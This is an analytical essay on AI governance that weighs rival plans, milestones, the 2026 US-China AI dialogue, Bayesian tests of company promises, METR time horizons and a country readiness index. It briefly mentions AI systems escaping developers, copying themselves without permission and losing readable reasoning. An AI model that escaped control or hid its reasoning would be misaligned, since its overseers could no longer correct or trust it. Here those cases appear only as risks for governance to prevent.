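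Embedded evaluators are the easiest part because a company can admit them whatever its rivals do. Coordination on pace is harder. American companies would probably need something like the antitrust exemption on Muehlhauser's 2023 list, and how long they could slow down without China would depend on the size of their lead. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's June essay had presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. It may be hard to persuade China to slow down while democracies are building such an alliance.

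Barnett and Scher pose research questions and don't set milestones. The ones below follow from the conditions that each plan has to meet.

| Plan | Three observable milestones | Observation that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | (1) The US and China publish a common list of forbidden AI activities. (2) A shared register covers every large AI data centre. (3) Inspectors from each country visit a site in the other. | A developer trains a dangerous model on hardware too small or too common to track. |
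| US national project | (1) Leading US companies merge their frontier work into one federal project. (2) Expert hackers with a state's resources try to steal its models and fail. (3) The project stops a training run because its own safety tests require it. | A rival matches or steals the project's best model. |
| Light-touch regulation | (1) All companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. (2) Defenders fix software flaws faster than attackers using AI can exploit them. (3) Leading developers can protect their models from foreign states. | A freely downloadable model helps a small group to kill large numbers of people. |
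| Threat of sabotage | (1) Both governments state which AI projects they would not tolerate. (2) One of them detects such a project early and objects. (3) The other stops the project. | A rival's powerful new system comes as a surprise, or an act of sabotage leads to military retaliation. |
| Coordinated slowdown | (1) Outside evaluators work inside every leading company. (2) Rival companies delay comparable models under a shared rule. (3) Chinese developers accept the same rule. | One company breaks the rule and the others speed up to match it. |

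Milestones are hardest to observe for the theory that relies on the threat of sabotage. A government that finds a secret project may want to hide how it found it, and a project that stops may never have been public. Outsiders could easily mistake a working standoff for a lack of interest in AI, or the reverse.

An achievement that advances one plan can also set back another. If American companies made their systems impossible for China to penetrate, supporters of the national project would count it as a milestone, but it would be a problem for supporters of deterrence, whose plan needs security strong enough to stop terrorists and weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. Maas wants the field to avoid this kind of damage between perspectives. Other achievements help almost everybody. Barnett and Scher note that measuring what each country's AI can do and keeping dangerous systems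 from spreading would serve both the halt and the national project, so these goals are safer to work on while people still disagree about the plan.

### The US-China dialogue as a test

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. At the end of the visit, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's Foreign Ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for the two governments to communicate about AI-related incidents. The Trump administration calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

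Even the number of meetings is a poor indicator here, because the two governments differ on which AI dialogue was the first. China's Commerce Ministry had already counted a first dialogue at trade talks in the United States that month, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

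On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping AI under human control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant in September to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development.

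Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go further than Joe Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. It also bears on Muehlhauser's worst-case example of automated nuclear command. The Chinese account was more cautious, mentioning human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards, but when an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they hadn't gone into definitions, as Realitatea reported in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între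 patru ochi*.

The two governments then scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of whether it took place or what it decided. Other contacts continued. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and that a working group on unsafe military encounters met later that month. Trump and Xi were due to meet within days, for the fourth time that year.

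The incident channel is the most concrete part of the arrangement, but much of it is still missing. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country alerts the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the system. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements in mid-November still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

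A supporter of the **halt** should count all this as slight progress. Talks about testing might persuade officials on both sides that the danger is real, which was the most important step in the derivation above. An alert channel would also help with what Barnett and Scher call acute risk mitigation, which means handling emergencies such as an AI system escaping its developers. But the two governments haven't forbidden any AI activity or agreed to inspections, so the plan has reached none of its three milestones.

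Someone who wants a **national project** would probably care more about the US Commerce Department's further restrictions, on 16 November, on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The dialogue helps this plan if it lowers the risk of war during the race, but harms it if it leads to limits on American development.

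Supporters of **light-touch regulation** can be fairly pleased with the dialogue, since it addresses shared dangers without requiring companies to slow down. But the channel might still lead to more regulation than they want, because it can't be reliable without the compulsory incident reports that Triolo describes.

The dialogue may help **deterrence** most. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. If the United States had no trusted way to explain what happened, China could treat the accident as an attack and retaliate. The alert channel and the military talks could each prevent this. The dialogue would do little for the plan's other requirement, though, because exchanging testing methods doesn't reveal what a rival is secretly building.

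For the **slowdown**, the two governments could use the dialogue to negotiate Amodei's third step, but they haven't agreed to discuss pace. Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that they next discuss a more modest topic, what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would be progress for this plan, and probably for the halt as well.

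So a single diplomatic event gives some support to several plans but very little to the two that depend on restraint by both countries. Anyone who calls it a milestone should say which plan it is a milestone for.

### Why the safety has to last

A plan could reach every milestone in the table and still do little for the long-term future if the danger returned soon afterwards. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extends a simple model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show how much a plan's long-term value depends on whether the danger returns.

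In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Let *V* be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again, which are worth *V*. So:

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*), which gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

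Now suppose that a policy removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and doesn't affect later centuries. The chance of survival rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. The policy is therefore worth:

*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If the risk is 20%, removing a tenth of it raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Survival is then worth five centuries, or 5*v*, so the gain is 0.02 × 5*v* = 0.1*v*. If the risk is 2%, the chance of survival rises by 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again 0.1*v*. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one extra century.

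With ten billion people in a century, 0.1*v* is comparable to a billion lives, which is still a lot by ordinary standards. But it is far less than the value claimed in the longtermist argument. Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate was a hundred trillion future people. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected number is four centuries' worth, or 40 billion. Somebody who thinks existential risk is very high and will stay high has much less reason to think the far future should dominate our decisions.

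More durable policies do better in this model, but perhaps by less than one might expect. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century is worth *f*/(1 − *f*) × *v*/*r*. When the risk is 20%, a 10% cut is worth five ninths of a century and a 90% cut is worth 45 centuries.

The usual reply is that we live in a "time of perils". On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but risk will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Saving this century would then give us a good chance of a very long future. If the dangerous period lasts *N* centuries and the later, safe world is worth *V*ₛ, the policy is worth:

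*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *V*ₛ.

The first term can never exceed *v*, so any very large value has to come from the second. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
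| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 3.0*v* | 0.1*v* |

(At one point Thorstad's text gives 160*v* for a later risk of 0.1%. His formula and his own table both give 16*v*.)

The reply works only if the period of danger is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect either, and he examines three arguments that we do. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more united. But a united world would have only twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population, and less than seven times as many as China or India, which each have over 15%. Thorstad thinks a twentyfold increase in concern is far too small for the argument to work. Another is that settling other planets would protect us. This would help against asteroids,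 but most of the danger comes from people and their technology. Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, out of a total of 1 in 6.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the main worries, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, come from technology. The result also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, but in practice each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

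These objections are good, but they don't settle the matter for AI governance. Thorstad leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. Some supporters of a national project hope for something close to this. He also concludes only that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. If we give a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table and otherwise expect constant risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is still worth about 16*v*. It would be worth less than a single century only if we put the chance of the favourable case below about 0.6%.

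Much therefore depends on whether a plan could make the world permanently safer. A standoff based on sabotage looks weak because each generation has to keep it going and could fail, which leaves the risk nearly constant. A halt can do better, but only if researchers use the time to learn how to build safe systems, so progress in alignment during the halt matters at least as much as the treaty that begins it. A national project might produce a lasting regime, but that regime could also be the lock-in that Barnett and Scher fear.

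It is not yet clear that the US-China dialogue can last even a few years. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump had two years left in the White House, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If their successors kept an alert channel open and used it, that would be much better evidence of lasting safety than the announcement.

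## What makes an observation evidence of progress

Someone who has settled on a plan still has to judge whether it is working. Proof points help with this. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each proof point should change their mind.

### Bayes's theorem and a company's promises

Let *H* be a hypothesis and *E* an observation. Then:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) / [*P*(*E* | *H*) × *P*(*H*) + *P*(*E* | not *H*) × *P*(not *H*)]

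*P*(*H*) is the prior, the probability somebody gives the hypothesis before making the observation, and *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability they should give it afterwards. *P*(*E* | *H*) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and *P*(*E* | not *H*) is its probability if the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is *P*(*E* | *H*) divided by *P*(*E* | not *H*). If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence for or against the hypothesis. A proof point has a ratio well above 1.

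Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safety commitments bind it, meaning that the company would keep them even at serious cost. The company then publishes a detailed safety policy. A company that meant its commitments would very probably do this, so the official puts the chance at 90%. But a company that didn't mean them might publish a policy too, to reassure customers or head off regulation, and the official puts that chance at 70%. The new probability is:

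0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76, or about 36%.

Suppose instead that the company halts a valuable project because its own tests found a danger, and loses a lot of money. The official thinks this has a 50% chance if the commitments bind, since even a sincere company may not run into a danger that serious, and a 10% chance if they don't. The probability that the commitments bind then rises to 0.15 / 0.22, or about 68%.

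The same figures also show what the official should conclude if neither event happens:

| Observation | Chance if commitments bind | Chance if they don't | Official's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes a policy | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Company publishes no policy | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Company halts a project at real cost | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Company halts nothing | 50% | 90% | 19% |

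Publishing a policy is weak evidence that a company is sincere, but failing to publish one is fairly strong evidence that it isn't. So it can make sense to demand a policy from every company and still give little credit to those that comply.

These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If an insincere company had a 30% chance of halting the project anyway, perhaps because the product was selling badly, the halt would raise the official's probability only to 42%. Anyone who wants to use a halt as a proof point therefore has to ask what the company gave up and whether it had another reason to halt.

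Weak evidence can add up, but slowly. It would take six or seven independent observations, each as informative as the published policy, to match one costly halt. A policy, a press release about it and a speech by the chief executive about it are closer to one observation than three.

### Why safe years say little

The most natural sign of success would be that no catastrophe has happened. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that governance has cut the annual risk of an AI catastrophe to 1% and that the risk is still 2%. Ten years then pass safely. The chance of this is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if the annual risk is 1%, and 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, if it is 2%. The probability that the risk is 1% rises from 50% to:

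0.904 / (0.904 + 0.817) = 52.5%.

At this rate, it would take about 108 safe years to reach 75% and about 216 to reach 90%. Yet the chance of catastrophe over the decade is 18.3% at the higher risk and 9.6% at the lower one, so a policy could prevent nearly half of the expected catastrophes with almost no visible effect on the record. If the catastrophe would have killed everybody, even the small update is open to doubt, because nobody would have survived to observe it.

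People learn faster from events that happen more often. Suppose that good governance would reduce serious but survivable AI accidents from an average of ten a year to five, and that accidents happen independently. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that governance was good would raise that to about 82% after a single year with five accidents. But it is hard to know whether the accidents share causes with the catastrophe. The count can also mislead because a good reporting law will make companies report accidents they used to hide, so the figures might rise in a year when safety improves.

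### Time left and readiness

Making the world safer requires institutions that are ready before dangerous AI systems arrive. Indicators of AI progress show how much time is left, and indicators of governance progress show how prepared the institutions are. People who track only one can easily misjudge whether institutions will be ready in time.

Suppose a country needs five years to build a competent AI inspectorate, and forecasters expect transformative AI in eight. Two years later, the work is on schedule, with three years left, but forecasters now expect transformative AI in three years too. Every governance indicator has improved, yet the country's margin has shrunk from three years to zero.

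Governments have often known too little about AI progress to make this comparison. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments should build their own capacity to track it. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating a measurement over time to show changes. In 2018, for example, researchers on the Gender Shades project tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM responded by updating its system. Whittlestone and Clark want such results to be produced continuously, because a single audit soon goes out of date.

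Monitoring several areas also lets a government compare them. If AI tools for attacking computer systems were improving much faster than tools for defending them, the government could try to restore the balance. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not do this work, private companies would pay for measurement that suited their commercial interests. Clark worked at a private company, Anthropic. Building a public monitoring office would count as governance progress, even though the office would mostly measure AI progress.

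### Canaries

People who track AI progress have many benchmarks and papers to choose from, but most are weak evidence of how close transformative AI is. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to identify the advances that matter most as warnings. It calls them "canaries", after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

Their method starts from a particular event, such as AI that can do most economically useful work, and has three steps:

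1. **Experts list the milestones on the way to the event.** The organisers ask people only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone, reached when somebody overcomes it.
2. **The experts draw a causal graph.** Each milestone is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. The experts can draw separate graphs and then merge them in discussion, or build one together and vote where they can't agree.
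3. **They look for the points that matter most.** A milestone is a canary if many arrows lead out of it, because it opens the way to many later capabilities. It is also a canary if it is a bottleneck, with no other route to something important beyond it.

Cremer and Whittlestone sketched a way to identify advances that could help people use AI to manipulate voters. Organisers would interview the people who run online influence campaigns about what holds them back. If they said that voters stop talking once they realise they are talking to a bot, language experts would map the advances that could make bots more convincing, and regulators could then watch for those advances.

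Cremer and Whittlestone tried the later steps on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They drew a graph from Cremer's earlier interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning, and found three candidate canaries. The first was the ability to form abstract representations whose parts a system can separate and recombine, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and several other skills. The second was flexible memory, which would help a system keep learning and revise what it had learned. The third was the ability to reason about things that are not directly visible, such as another person's intentions.

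Cremer and Whittlestone drew this graph by themselves, so it lacks the expert debate that is supposed to make the method reliable, and they acknowledge that it is far from definitive. Any canary might also give almost no warning if the capabilities beyond it followed within months. A good graph could even speed up AI development by showing researchers what to work on. Cremer and Whittlestone still think a structured guess is better than the unstructured guesses policymakers would otherwise use. They would set a low bar for calling something a canary, since watching a few harmless advances does less harm than missing a dangerous one.

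The candidates can also be very hard to date. Two experts could argue for years about when AI acquired flexible memory.

### The milestones that AI researchers name

More recent suggestions are easier to check. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) focuses on AI that can automate AI research. If each generation of such systems built a better one, progress could become extremely fast. The study draws on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and other organisations. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

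The interviewer asked interviewees what they would expect to see on the way there, or what would change their minds. Twenty-two of the interviews covered this.

| Milestone | Interviews | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability, including work on long tasks | 8 | AI writes 10,000 lines of code without an error |
| Demonstrations of autonomous research | 5 | AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided |
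| Growth in output | 3 | Companies no longer need human researchers |
| Faster work by human researchers | 3 | AI makes them ten times as productive |
| Secrecy about the best models | 2 | Companies keep them to speed up their own research |

A researcher at a frontier company added milestones about how well people understand models. Developers might lose the ability to tell how a model works, then lose the readable reasoning that models produce on the way to an answer. Finally, a model might achieve things it could not explain to people even if it tried its best.

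Several researchers mentioned the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. One of the researchers assumed that the horizon would keep doubling every four months and thought 40 hours, a working week, might be five doublings away. That would take 20 months and put the milestone in the spring of 2027.

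This is a much better milestone than flexible memory because it has a number, a rough date and an organisation that publishes the results. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a system could pass 40 hours without METR being able to confirm it. People choosing a milestone also need to check that somebody will still be able to measure it when systems approach it.

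Secrecy could cause a bigger problem. Twenty of the researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. If those who expect secrecy are right, the absence of a powerful public model is weak evidence of how much time is left. Governments may need disclosure rules to keep their indicators of AI progress working.

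The study is limited evidence of what AI researchers think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, who were not chosen at random, and most did not take part. People at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. A list of milestones drawn from only one of these groups would probably look different.

### What a usable milestone needs

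A milestone is evidence of progress only if people who disagree about the world would still agree on whether it had been reached. It therefore needs a date, a threshold, a named source that settles the question, and a result that would count as failure. If there is no date, supporters can always say that success is still coming. They can also count almost any event as success if there is no threshold.

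The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is a good test of these requirements. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, manage the campaign. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions of AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit in any circumstances, and calls for the agreement to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The campaign suggests possible prohibitions, such as giving AI control over nuclear launches or building systems that can copy themselves without human permission, but does not endorse any particular one.

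| Requirement | What the call provides | A version that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Date | End of 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Threshold | An operational agreement with robust enforcement; no list of prohibitions or necessary countries | Twenty states, including the US and China, sign a text that forbids one named AI behaviour and provides for inspections |
| Source | None named | The office that keeps the official list of signatures |
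| Failure | Not defined | No such text has twenty signatures on the date |

The campaign's account of the next steps makes the threshold even less clear. It suggests that by the end of 2026 the UN General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could issue a statement launching them. Either would only start a negotiation, which is far less than an operational agreement. Supporters and critics could therefore disagree about whether such a statement was a success, and both could quote the campaign in support.

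Much of what governments have agreed on predates the call, which was launched in September 2025. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the European Union's AI Act bans some uses within the EU. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. These agreements show that governments can accept limits on AI, but they can't be evidence that the campaign is working.

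The campaign reports that in its first six months it held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty. The same six areas of danger, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks, came up at every workshop. When the campaign began, the OECD counted over 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations as supporters. The campaign now claims over 300 and more than 90.

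Workshops and signatures are outputs, and their likelihood ratio is close to 1 because an energetic campaign would produce them whether or not governments were moving towards an agreement. The shared list of dangers is slightly better evidence, although the same organisers convened all the workshops. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Its account mentions a workshop held during the summit but no such endorsement.

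That account predates the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance in Geneva, so it doesn't cover the second half of the year. The closest thing to a new red line since then is probably the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, but it covers only two countries and would not meet the call's standard. The full demand therefore looks very likely to fail, but a resolution or ministerial statement could still meet the softer target before the year ends.

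### How much a missed deadline proves

European specialists had low expectations of global agreements even before the campaign began. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out the range of expert opinion on a policy question. In mid-2024 it involved 29 policymakers, academics and others, of whom 22 answered the first round. One item described a world in which treaties or international bodies had created "robust instruments of global AI governance" by the end of the decade.

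| Rating | How probable | How desirable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (very likely / very desirable) | 5% | 57% |
| 4 | 23% | 29% |
| 3 (neutral) | 36% | 10% |
| 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 (very unlikely / very undesirable) | 5% | 0% |
| **Average** | **2.9** | **4.4** |

86% wanted these instruments, but only 28% thought them likely. The study found a similar gap for citizen participation in AI governance. In the second round, the experts rated the UN as the least important of five routes to global cooperation, behind technical standards and international agreements among smaller groups of states. The UN is central to several steps that the Red Lines campaign proposes.

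The panel was small and included only two people from industry in the first round. The experts answered on a five-point scale, so a rating of 3 does not mean a 50% chance. The word "robust" also leaves room for disagreement about what they were rating. Their doubts still matter for how we interpret a missed deadline.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments are seriously moving towards enforceable red lines. If they are, they might still have only a 15% chance of finishing an agreement by the end of 2026, little more than a year after the call. If they aren't, the chance might be 1%. An agreement would raise the 30% to about 87%, while a missed deadline would lower it only to about 27%, because a miss was likely either way.

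An ambitious milestone may still help a campaign, because it can attract attention and put pressure on governments. But judging whether the work is succeeding also requires easier milestones, which would probably be reached if the work were succeeding and probably wouldn't be if it were failing. For red lines, one such milestone could be a draft text that names at least one prohibited behaviour and has the public support of several governments with large AI industries. If no such text appeared within eighteen months, supporters would have good reason to reconsider their approach.

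### Goodhart's law

A disadvantage of a precise milestone is that people can aim at it. Under Goodhart's law, as it is usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

One possible indicator is the share of new models that outside testers had for at least a month before release. Suppose a company releases two powerful models a year and lets testers examine one, so its share is 50%. The government then announces that it will favour companies with a share of at least 90% when it awards contracts. The company could meet this target by sending both powerful models to the testers. It could also release eight minor variants of an old model and have all of those tested. Its share would then be 90%, but one powerful model would still reach the public untested.

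Suppose that before the announcement, a high share was 80% likely for a company that took testing seriously and 20% likely for one that didn't. By Bayes's theorem, a high share would then have raised a 30% belief that the company was serious to 63%. Once contracts depend on the share, the chances might be 95% and 85%, and the same result would raise the belief only to 32%. Both kinds of company are now more likely to have a high share, but the two chances are so close that a high share is almost no evidence that a company is serious.

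Some researchers in the interview study saw a similar difficulty with red lines. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about. A line at a particular benchmark score is easy to check, but a system might become dangerous without reaching that score, or reach it and be harmless. This matters most when crossing the line automatically triggers a response. Another researcher, who had left a frontier company, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will give some wrong results, but everyone can see whether somebody has broken it.

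The best defence is to use several indicators that are hard to satisfy together without doing the real work. For outside testing, a government could track:

- the share of powerful models that testers examined, with "powerful" defined by the computing power used in training
- how many serious faults the testers found before release
- how many serious faults users and independent researchers found afterwards
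- how often the company delayed or changed a model because of what the testers found

A company that gives testers a weakened version of its model will have fewer faults found before release but more found afterwards. If it reports many trivial faults to look responsible, it will have few delays or changes to show for them. Minor variants no longer help because they aren't counted.

Whether one trick can satisfy every indicator matters more than how many indicators there are. Suppose a sincere company has a 60% chance of doing well on all of them. If an insincere company can use a single trick to do equally well, its chance is also 60%, and the government learns nothing about a company's sincerity from good results. If improving one indicator tends to worsen another, the insincere company's chance might fall to 10%, and good results would raise the government's estimate that the company is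 sincere from 30% to 72%.

The government should choose the indicators before it sees the results. Otherwise a company, or an official who wants to claim success, can pick whichever figures look good. The government also needs enough information to check the figures, which may be one reason several of the researchers who doubted fixed red lines preferred mandatory reporting and closer monitoring. Inspectors could also choose some models at random for a much deeper examination, so that no company knows in advance which ones to prepare.

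## Laws, institutions and company conduct as indicators

In 2026, Europe gained new AI enforcement powers, six companies signed an accord in Washington, several developers rewrote their safety policies, and OpenAI twice stopped training its best models. Some of these events are much more directly connected to lower risk than others.

### From adoption to lower risk

We can divide the path from a new rule to lower risk into five stages. Suppose a country decides that developers must let inspectors examine powerful models before release.

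| Stage | What an observer would see | How the next stage can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adoption | Parliament passes the law | Nobody gets the money or staff to apply it |
| 2. Capacity | An inspectorate has a budget, technical experts and legal powers | The inspectors don't use their powers |
| 3. Enforcement | Inspectors demand documents, order changes or impose fines | Companies pay the fines and carry on |
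| 4. Costly change in conduct | A company delays or alters a model that it wanted to sell | The change deals with a minor danger, or a rival releases a similar model |
| 5. Lower risk | Serious accidents and near misses become rarer as AI grows more capable | (This is the aim) |

The same stages apply to a company's promise. The company adopts the promise by publishing a policy, builds capacity by giving a safety team the authority to stop a launch, and enforces the promise when that team stops a launch over colleagues' objections.

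Evidence that one stage has been reached does not show that the next has been, because each stage needs something new. A parliament can pass a law with votes alone, but an inspectorate needs money and skilled people. Inspectors then have to be willing to confront rich companies, and perhaps the governments of the countries where those companies are based.

Companies may not change their conduct even if inspectors catch every breach and collect every fine. Suppose a company with yearly sales of €20 billion expects to gain €2 billion by releasing a model before it has finished the required tests. If the maximum fine is 3% of sales, or €600 million, the company still comes out €1.4 billion ahead.

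The stages can also occur out of order. A company may comply before a law takes effect, or halt a project after an accident without being required to. A regulator that has never fined anyone may be overseeing companies that follow the rules, or it may not be checking. The number of inspections would help distinguish these cases. Costly conduct, such as halting a project, is the strongest evidence when the company had no other reason for it.

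### Grading governments from S to D

Most comparisons of national AI policy count laws and strategies. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) also look for records of what governments did with those laws and strategies. They led the project for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The contributors included people from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba Cloud and other companies that AI rules affect.

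The project covers 24 countries and relies on public information up to 31 August 2026. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The questions are grouped into 22 indicators, and each country receives a tier for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The researchers check the conditions for S first and work down until the country meets all the conditions for a tier. They don't add up or weight the yes answers.

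For incident reporting, the conditions are:

| Tier | What the country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Everything in tier A and arrangements for sharing information, plus either coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database |
| A | A reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and an official record since 2024 of dealing with a specific incident |
| B | A channel, a duty or a sharing arrangement; or both an official record and a response to a listed incident |
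| C | Either an official record or a response to a listed incident |
| D | None of these |

Suppose one country has a reporting channel, a legal duty, coverage of near misses and a sharing arrangement, but no record of ever dealing with an incident. It has four yes answers and gets a B. A second country has only three, for a channel, a duty and one recorded case, but gets an A. A simple count would rank the first country higher, so the tiers do give more weight to handling an incident than to having formal arrangements. But tier B is very broad, since a country with only a web form for reports would also get a B.

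Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". These are some of the results:

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies | 14 |
| Safety research | 11 |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
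| Incident reporting | 6 |
| Registering and auditing AI systems | 6 |
| Control over deployment | 5 |
| Governance of data, supply chains and open models | 5 |

Of the project's six broad areas, countries did best on institutions and organisation, where 51% of assessments were S or A, and worst on accountability, where 27% were. The 13 high-income countries were clearly better prepared than the other 11.

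The indicators measure different stages. The standards indicator measures adoption, since a country can reach tier A by publishing some standards, joining the international committee on AI standards and announcing a work plan. More than half of the countries reached tier S or A on coordination and regulators, which mostly measures capacity because those tiers require a body with the relevant responsibilities and some published output.

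More than half of the countries reached S or A on laws and policies. A country can get an A there with one binding rule, or even a pending bill, if an authority has also opened an investigation into a specific AI product. Tier A on control over deployment is much harder to reach, because an authority must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Only five countries met the full conditions. Many governments have therefore begun to investigate particular products, but few have both the power to stop one and a record of using it.

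Very little in the project concerns the fourth stage. Some questions cover whether companies publish safety tests or report progress on their commitments, but none covers what a company gave up. Nothing measures the fifth stage, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh claim only to measure readiness. They note in their method that "adoption of a rule is not equivalent to implementation".

A "no" in the figures means only that the researchers found no evidence, so secretive governments may look less prepared than they are. Some facts count more than once. A seat on the standards committee helps a country under both standards and international participation, and EU law counts separately for France, Germany and Italy. Decisions by privacy and consumer regulators count too, so a country could earn credit for enforcement by blocking a chatbot over data protection. A longtermist would learn little from that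 about the country's ability to stop a dangerous model. The project leaves out military AI.

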